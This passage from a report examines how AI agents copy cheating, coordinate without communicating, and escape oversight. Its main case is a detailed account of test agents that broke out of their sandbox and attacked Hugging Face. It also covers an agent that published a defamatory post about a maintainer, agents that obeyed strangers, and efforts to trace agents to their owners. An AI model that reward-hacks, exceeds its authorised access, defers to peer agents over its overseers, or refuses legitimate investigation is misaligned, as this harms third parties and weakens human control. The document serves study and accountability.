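The study provides weaker evidence about whether such a campaign would persuade anyone. Ordinary users re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the first condition and 1.19 times in the third, but these users were agents running on the same model as the campaigners. The simulated site also had no moderators, and a fifth of its accounts belonged to the campaign.

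### One accepted example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test, but an agent could report the fault.

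When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. When that record showed a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

An experiment by Vaid comes close to measuring participation thresholds by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to three. With OpenAI's gpt-4.1, 9 per cent of agents cheated after seeing none, 86 per cent after seeing one and 94 per cent after seeing three. In Granovetter's terms, about 9 per cent of these agents had a threshold of 0 and another 77 per cent had a threshold of 1. Earlier cheats had less effect on the newer gpt-5.6-terra, which cheated in 17, 58 and 68 per cent of cases after seeing none, one and three.

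Once one agent in a crowd like this starts, nearly all the others can join in the next round, whereas Granovetter's crowd of 100 needs a long chain of joiners. A large group is also likely to contain an agent that starts. If 20 agents each have an independent 9 per cent chance of cheating first, at least one will do so about 85 per cent of the time.

In the threshold model, an agent's choice depends only on how many others are acting, but Vaid's agents also responded to what happened to the cheat. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

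To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

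Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early on. After one warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as already accepted. In the networks, cheating stood at 12 per cent after three rounds with warnings and 30 per cent without them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

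These experiments used only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Outside a laboratory, agents partly choose what they see. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident probably found their message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board may have changed their behaviour less than you would expect from Vaid's figures.

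### Agents that obey strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six OpenClaw agents that, unlike Vaid's, had owners to answer to. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, files and access to a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it did not look harmful. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, one agent sent a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. The agents refused some requests, such as one for their configuration files.

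They were also poor at recognising their owners. An agent called Ash spotted a researcher posing as its owner in one conversation but believed the same person in a new one, and deleted its own files when asked. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner falsely told Ash that a named man was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and people were asking about it within minutes.

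Unsafe practices also passed between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" that they wrote together in a document the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added special days with their own rules. Ash followed these rules and tried to persuade another agent to shut down. It also shared the document, without being asked, with a third agent, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too. Moltbook's instruction file carries the same risk.

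Caution could spread in the same way. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received the same request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed the requests, Doug warned that the researcher was trying the same thing on both of them, and Mira agreed to stop complying. In another test, an agent refused to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, no matter how the researcher disguised them.

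Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong, so their cases don't show how often it does. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely worked alone for long, even when told to. Still, the cases suggest that if 5,000 agents join a boycott, some may have joined because a stranger asked them to.

### The same choice without communicating

Agents can also act together without any contact. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often settle on the same obvious choice, such as meeting at the main railway station at noon. Such a choice is now called a Schelling point.

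In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared 301 people with 16 models on 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants could give any valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some earned one for differing from their partner. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
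|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models chose 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time when any positive number would do, but 78.8 per cent of the time when they had to match, so they were not simply repeating their favourite answers.

These agreement rates for pairs also set a minimum for how much of a crowd would give the same answer. If a share pᵢ of a crowd gives answer i, two random members agree with probability Σpᵢ², which can't be larger than the biggest share because the shares add up to 1. An average agreement rate of 72 per cent therefore means that, on average, at least 720 of 1,000 copies would give the same answer.

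Suppose 1,000 owners each tell an agent to protest against a bank at whatever time would get the most attention. If the agents run on one model and expect others to join, many may choose the same hour although nobody proposed it. Using several models would weaken this effect, but on these figures a crowd split evenly between four models would still have an agreement rate of about 57 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for people.

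The same tendency makes Chopra's ticket stampede harder to avoid. Two copies of a model trying to choose different nights could still choose the same one. In the experiment, copies trying to give different answers matched on 27 per cent of questions. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered this by only two percentage points. Giving the agents different personalities, based on the people in the study, brought them closer to human behaviour, but they still matched more often than people did. When each copy listed up to 100 possible answers and picked one at random, the two matched only 12 per cent of the time.

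People and agents may also find different choices obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they may then fail to coordinate with each other when they can't communicate much. Agents that joined a human protest could all arrive at the same wrong time.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model would find each other even when their instructions forbade cooperation. The copies took a quiz, each with only some of the answers. They could share answers on a wiki, but only if they happened to choose the same page. Across five open models, copies found and used a missing answer in 17 per cent of cases with two copies and 56 per cent with 128.

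Much of that rise can occur without any change in how each copy behaves. If each of h copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the answer where another will look, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ʰ. That is 10 per cent for one copy and 57 per cent for eight. Tan and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict the results for groups of up to 16 from the behaviour of pairs, usually to within about two percentage points.

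Larger groups did better than this predicted, partly because some copies responded to what others had already written. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B shared an answer 38 per cent of the time after seeing a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68 per cent after seeing one with 32 to 63. When the researchers showed pairs of copies a page from a 64-copy game, sharing rose from 20 to 63 per cent, so the page itself caused the increase. This resembles a participation threshold, except that these copies had no reason to fear acting alone.

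With 128 copies, success ranged from 13 to 93 per cent across models. In groups of 16, the rule against sharing reduced success in 8 of the 14 models tested, and more capable models did not cooperate more. Mixed groups did worse than the average of the same models in single-model groups, because copies mostly met other copies of the same model. Two copies of Gemma chose the same page 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

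A movement whose members use three or four models could therefore contain three or four groups of agents, with the agents in each group acting alike without any plan. A developer could also change a whole group's behaviour by updating its model, even though none of the owners had changed their minds.

This makes false crowds harder to identify. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that Luca Luceri, one of Orlando's co-authors, and his colleagues suggest that platforms look for accounts that share the same content and quickly reinforce each other. But agents that run on the same model could show this pattern even if their owners have no connection. An investigator who saw hundreds of them choose the same target in the same minute might reasonably look for an organiser when there was none.

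### Owners with different aims

Orlando's campaigners all promoted one candidate, and Vaid's agents all had the same kind of task and the same rule. Owners who support the same boycott agree on much less. Their agents would need to stop at different points, because one owner may only want to stop buying, another may be happy for an agent to write to newspapers, and a third might approve of blocking the company's website.

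Simulations in which everyone has the same aim can't show whether agents would respect such limits when others went further. Vaid's results are discouraging, because most agents broke an explicit rule after one accepted example. But cheating on a programming test didn't put any owner at risk of losing a job or being sued. An agent told that its owner couldn't risk legal trouble might have a much higher threshold, or might follow the others anyway.

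Giving agents different personalities is a poor substitute for giving them different owners, because an owner can read what the agent did, object, and change its instructions. A more useful experiment would give agents running on the same model to people who disagree about a campaign, let the agents see each other's actions, and count how often each agent went beyond what its owner would accept.

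*Agents of Chaos* involved real owners, but Doug and Mira, the two agents that agreed to be more careful, both belonged to a researcher called Andy. When they disagreed about a file request, Mira asked Andy to decide. In a campaign with 5,000 owners, the agents would have no shared owner to ask.

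## The attack on Hugging Face: how agents without an appointed leader joined in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined an attack that no human had ordered. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found each other on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

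*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works.

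### From one request for help to 700 attackers

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

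An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task could not be done. Late on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, the 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

PHASEONE10841 was probably not essential. Agents had started leaving each other notes during training in May. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt a system on 6 July, without realising the board's significance. Other agents had set up a new board about five hours before PHASEONE10841's request, but it never became as popular.

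The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would reject a flag unless they had used the intended weakness. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer, and some started looking for information about it at Hugging Face. By then agents had got out of their test environment and onto the internet.

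For days, the agents repeated a mistaken belief about the scorer to each other. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had. A mistaken belief can move a crowd as well as a correct one. Many of Operation Payback's volunteers also acted on an unproven story about who had hired Aiplex.

Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort against Hugging Face. Then one agent found a way to get data out of the company's systems, and another confirmed that it worked and told the board. By the afternoon, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active had joined in, some only briefly. Overall, a smaller share took part, 700 out of 1,200, probably because many of the others had stopped before the attack began or arrived after its peak.

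In Granovetter's model, people join because enough others already have. In this attack, the surge followed proof that it could succeed, which would have made joining look more worthwhile to all the agents at once. The number already taking part may have mattered too. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

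The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets.

### Why they joined, and what they knew

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

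| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or computers that all could use | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the group had divided it up | 25 |
| To restart the program in their own task | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

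The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the figures suggest that most agents joined without an order. In the first public account of the motive, a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been after test solutions. That seems to have been the main motive of only about 30 of the 100 agents, while about 60 seem to have mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

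Few agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, but many did help. They shared discoveries they no longer needed for their own tasks, and some passed on their notes before their runs ended. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists this "peer altruism" among the surprising findings and says the agents did not free ride.

Many of these agents had little to lose by contributing, because their tasks were impossible or they believed that the scorer would disqualify them. They therefore had less reason to free ride than Olson's argument would lead one to expect in a group this large. One agent, which still had much of its computing budget left, hesitated to end its run early to test something for the group, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had also trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents, and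 believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of that training.

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Some refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw what the others were doing and concluded, "We should not." OpenAI adds that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what an agent did. Across about 1,300 transcripts, they found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. Some agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

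Some agents treated the board as the authority. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for "CONSENT or VETO". Another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had probably joined the attack too, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

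### Was it leaderless?

No one had given any agent authority over the others, so the attack was leaderless by this report's definition. But several agents chose goals, divided up work and recruited others, as organisers do.

The most prominent was a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task, which appeared about ten hours after the first message and had a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over. The successor split the effort to fool the scorer into projects and assigned them to other agents. It sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July. Over the periods when it was active, its share was roughly 10 per cent.

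The successor's influence reached further than that, because agents passed on parts of their assignments. When the investigators traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that led back to the successor. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

The successor sent some assignments in the attack on Hugging Face, but the main coordinators were other agents, including JAN183411, which had found a way to get deeper into the company's systems, and one called LILY. They sorted the attackers into "lanes", each with its own job. These coordinators resembled Freeman's informal elites, but they seem to have gained influence by running for longer or achieving something the others could use, rather than through friendship.

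Coordinators also persuaded agents to take risks for the group. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another told it that the result would save "hundreds" and added, "please honor commit". The reluctant agent had earlier reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It appears to have decided to go ahead, though the investigators were not sure that it did. Here an appeal to the group and to a promise seems to have taken the place of the coercion or separate rewards that Olson described.

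Agents could be too ready to obey other agents. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent, which had no right to authorise anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" On other occasions, agents ignored requests to pause or allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

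The agents also could not always be sure who was giving the instructions. On 13 July one agent admitted accidentally posting under another's name. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures, which let others check that a message came from the same sender as before. A signature could not show that the sender had any right to give orders, and one agent appears to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

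Activity fell sharply after about 01:30 on 12 July. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running. Many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, apparently because something outside the group had ended their runs. The attack had also failed to produce useful information about the scorer. These events therefore cannot show how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.

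A new coordinator was active the next day, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Agents could evidently replace a coordinator, at least in a smaller group. The group was "leaderless" in the sense that no agent held authority, but the term would be a poor description of how the agents worked, since they had coordinators.

### How Hugging Face learned who was behind it

Hugging Face noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company used an open model on its own computers instead.

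On 16 July Hugging Face announced that the attack had been "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents ran on. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of an OpenAI system and the same online storage account. These matches connected the two investigations, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

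Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the agents had done on its own, but it needed OpenAI's records to find out who owned them. If the owner had kept poor records or stayed silent, identifying it might have taken far longer than four days.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI said the incident "should never have occurred" and that its models' behaviour had fallen well short of what it wanted. It acknowledged weaknesses in its response to early warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

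OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate was made with hindsight, but it means that part of the failure lies with people who could have stopped the tests.

Accepting these failures is different from accepting legal liability. In September a public interest law group sued, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California sued in November, and the company complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging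 Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI let the outside investigators cover only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their evidence comes from the last week of that period. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

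The investigators first had access to about 80 transcripts and eventually to about 1,300, which they estimate cover a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the main model themselves. To analyse so much text, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

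A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access given to American transport accident investigators. The terms matter most for questions about OpenAI's own conduct, where the public still depends largely on the company's account.

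### What does not carry over to a movement

OpenAI owned all of these agents. They had similar tasks, and about 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model. Agents often understood very short messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing the same kind of work. The personal agents of people in a movement would have much less in common.

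Personal agents would also have more at stake than their own task, because joining an attack could expose their owners to prosecution. They would normally have more safeguards too. After the incident, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. That is the company's own measurement, and it does not show how the model would behave if hundreds of other agents were urging it on.

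All 700 agents had the same owner, so the two companies identified who stood behind the attack once they had matched their records. If the agents had belonged to 700 people, the same match might have identified only one of them. Investigators can also easily mistake a crowd for one attacker. Hugging Face's first account described a single "autonomous agent framework", although the agents had joined separately and for various reasons.

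## Tracing agents to their owners: a software dispute, a German wiki and proposals for agent identity

Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack on its servers, and the agents' owner identified itself within days. People who encounter a stranger's agent rarely have either advantage. In two other cases from 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on the agents' public posts. In one, the owner came forward but never gave a name. In the other, researchers guessed the owner correctly but could not be sure until the company confirmed it.

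### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026, a account named crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and the team had set this task aside for beginners. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

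The post persuaded some people. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

At first, outsiders could tell what kind of software it was but not who ran it. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed crab, prawn and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which suggested OpenClaw. A reader of Shambaugh's blog used an image search to identify the profile picture as Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

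According to Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, the account's GitHub activity shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Nobody types for 59 hours straight, so software almost certainly did most of the work. But the record would look the same if the owner had sent the agent an instruction at any time before it published the attack. The times of day didn't reveal where the owner lived, because the agent mostly replied to other people and so tended to follow their hours.

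The agent's own statements were little help in tracing its owner. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it not to waste time arguing, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

### An owner without a name

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked. To prove ownership, they would have to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test would show only that the person controlled the account.

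Six days after the attack, the owner posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. The Shamblog quotes it at length. The owner called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

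By this account, the owner sent the agent only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The owner said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. Afterwards they told the agent only that it "should act more professional". They did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days.

The owner also published the agent's "soul" file, which describes its intended personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God!" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the owner did not know when that instruction or a line about free speech had appeared. So the owner may not have known who wrote the instructions that best explain the attack.

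Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had written and published the post on its own, 20 per cent that the owner had ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human had written it while posing as an AI. The agent had researched and written long posts faster than a person could, and it later apologised, which a troll would be unlikely to do. But the evidence about the owner's instructions came largely from the owner, who had good reason to play down their part and could have invented the file. The odds are an informed victim's judgement, and a much better estimate would probably require the owner's complete message logs.

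Shambaugh described such agents as untraceable. That was roughly true for a private person, but a court might have learned more from GitHub, which probably had an email address and network records, and from the model companies, which may have had payment details. Shambaugh found clues to the owner's location and background but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

### Who was posting on DseWiki

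DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki about programming, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September 2026, researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts there under some 3,700 self-chosen names. The agents had been working on a timed research task and used the wiki to trade answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that attributing the agents to OpenAI was an educated guess by the researchers.

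The most obvious evidence was the account names. Roughly half referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The names were a good reason to look at OpenAI first, but they did not prove that it owned the agents. A prankster or a rival could have told agents to pose as OpenAI's, and one program can produce thousands of names as easily as ten.

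Network addresses are harder to fake. About 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The addresses make it unlikely that thousands of people were running the agents at home, but they do not identify OpenAI as the owner, because Microsoft rents Azure to many customers. If all of OpenAI's test agents ran on Azure, as did those of half the other companies that might have been responsible, the addresses would only double the odds that the agents were OpenAI's.

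The strongest evidence was a sequence of events in June. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the first successful post to 24 May and the peak to between 16 and 22 June. Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on 21 and 22 June, and the posts died out on the 22nd. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. A hoaxer could have picked the names and rented the servers, but would have struggled to get OpenAI's staff to visit a wiki that hardly anyone read.

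Even this evidence had other possible explanations. OpenAI's staff might have been investigating someone else's agents. The wiki's moderators had also been deleting pages that month, and the test might have ended. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that later finds pointed to agents active both before and after the period in the original report, so if OpenAI did step in on 22 June, it did not stop every agent of this kind.

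On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but it did not say what it had known or when. According to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Nolan reports that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to stay silent, and that OpenAI denied its lawyers had done so. If the June visitors were staff who understood what they had found, OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did, and before the attack on Hugging Face.

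The law may eventually provide a better record. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when the report arrived. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. Nolan found no equivalent duty in American law.

### From one wiki to dozens of sites

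After the researchers published the posts, other people could search for similar ones. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to a volunteer group that found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. However, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, most of these finds were small and nobody had tied most of the sites to a company.

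Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, later identified 18 sites, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*. Another later count, by Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale collective, listed credible finds on 23 sites, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx said. The lists may overlap, so adding them together could count some sites more than once.

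Matching names and phrases can show that two groups of posts probably came from the same kind of agent, but not that the agents had the same owner. Anyone could imitate the published posts after 4 September, but a match from May or June is much harder to explain as a copy.

Stronger evidence came from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. On 23 September it described three cases in which agents had tried to break into websites. It attributed two to OpenAI's agents, which had targeted an Australian government site for health statistics and Data USA, a site that displays public data. It could not say who owned the agents in the third case, at the University of New Mexico's digital library. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents had affected "several Australian government websites" during an internal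 test, but did not name them all. The Australian prime minister said the agents had downloaded unpublished statistics but no patient data.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported its own findings on 5 October. It described unapproved edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and published a list of the edits. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) points out that the foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. The foundation also said the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Some agents had also used the tool to take notes about their tasks, but the foundation did not think this had turned into coordination, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

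Volunteers and small organisations did much of this investigative work. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis. He told Reuters after the disclosure that OpenAI had not contacted him.

### What an agent could prove about itself

In December 2025, before either case, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reported on a workshop whose participants warned of a "traceability crisis". Most online activity is recorded on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action. The participants suggested that investigators might have to settle for probabilities, as Shambaugh and the Nightingale researchers largely did later, and called for minimum standards for agent identity.

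*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that any such standard has to link an action to an agent, and the agent to a person or organisation. Shambaugh knew from the start which account had attacked him, but he never learned which person or organisation was behind it.

Signed web requests mainly supply the first link. A company that runs agents creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its system uses the secret key to sign each request an agent sends, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Nobody without the secret key can forge the signature. The site's operator can then tell which company sent the request, but usually not which customer the agent was working for. To identify the customer, the operator would need the company's records.

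An agent identifier is similar to an aircraft's registration number. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed giving one to each running copy of an AI system. A website could use it to look up details such as safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact if something went wrong. The entry would not have to name the owner. Its value depends on who keeps the register, and because identifiers can be copied, a website also needs a signature showing that the agent is entitled to use the one it presents.

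Tobin South and colleagues went further in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed building on the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three credentials, which would identify the user, identify the agent, and record what the user had authorised the agent to do. A service could check all three before letting the agent in. If an owner said "I never wrote the letter", the record would show whether the owner had authorised the agent to write letters. It would help much less if the owner had authorised the agent to "help the campaign".

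| Scheme | What it proves | Who can check it | Who can name the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | The request came from whoever holds a published key | The website | Usually the company that holds the key |
| Agent identifier | Which agent this is, if a signature backs it up | Anyone the agent deals with | Whoever keeps the register, or everyone if the entry is public |
| Authenticated delegation | A user authorised this agent to do certain things | The service the agent wants to use | Whoever verified the user, and perhaps the service |
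| China's divided register | A verified person or organisation stands behind the agent | The service | An authority that can compel two agencies |

### China's divided register

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe is the most ambitious of these schemes. Their paper contains no results because they wrote it before the system's public launch, which the operators had scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. Two of the four authors work for bodies that help run the system.

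Each owner first proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. For each agent, the owner then registers a public key and accepts a credential that links the agent to a pseudonym. The ministry knows who the owner is but not which agents they have. A second agency, the State Information Center, knows each agent's pseudonym but not the person behind it.

When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents a signed proof with each call. The service can check that the agent has a verified owner without learning the owner's name. If the agent causes harm, the service's record shows which agent it was. A legal authority can then get the owner's pseudonym from the State Information Center and the owner's name from the ministry.

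Neither agency can name the owner alone, but the state can by compelling both. He and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier between the agencies is organisational, and that no mathematical safeguard stops an improper request once both have to comply. They argue that the division still helps because identifying an owner leaves a record at both agencies. That record protects the owner only if somebody independent can inspect it.

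If each agency gives in to one improper request in ten and they decide independently, both will give in to only one in a hundred. If one government can order both to comply, the risk goes back up to one in ten, or to whatever level that government chooses. Schemes that split a secret mathematically among several holders have the same weakness if all the holders are in one country.

Owners may also reveal themselves without any official request. Within one service, the agent's identifier stays the same, so the service can connect everything the agent has done there. He and colleagues treat how often the agent supplies a proof as a choice for designers. A proof for every message makes it easier to trace a particular act but creates a more detailed history, while a single proof at the start of a session reveals less but leaves gaps in the record.

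### What the schemes would have changed

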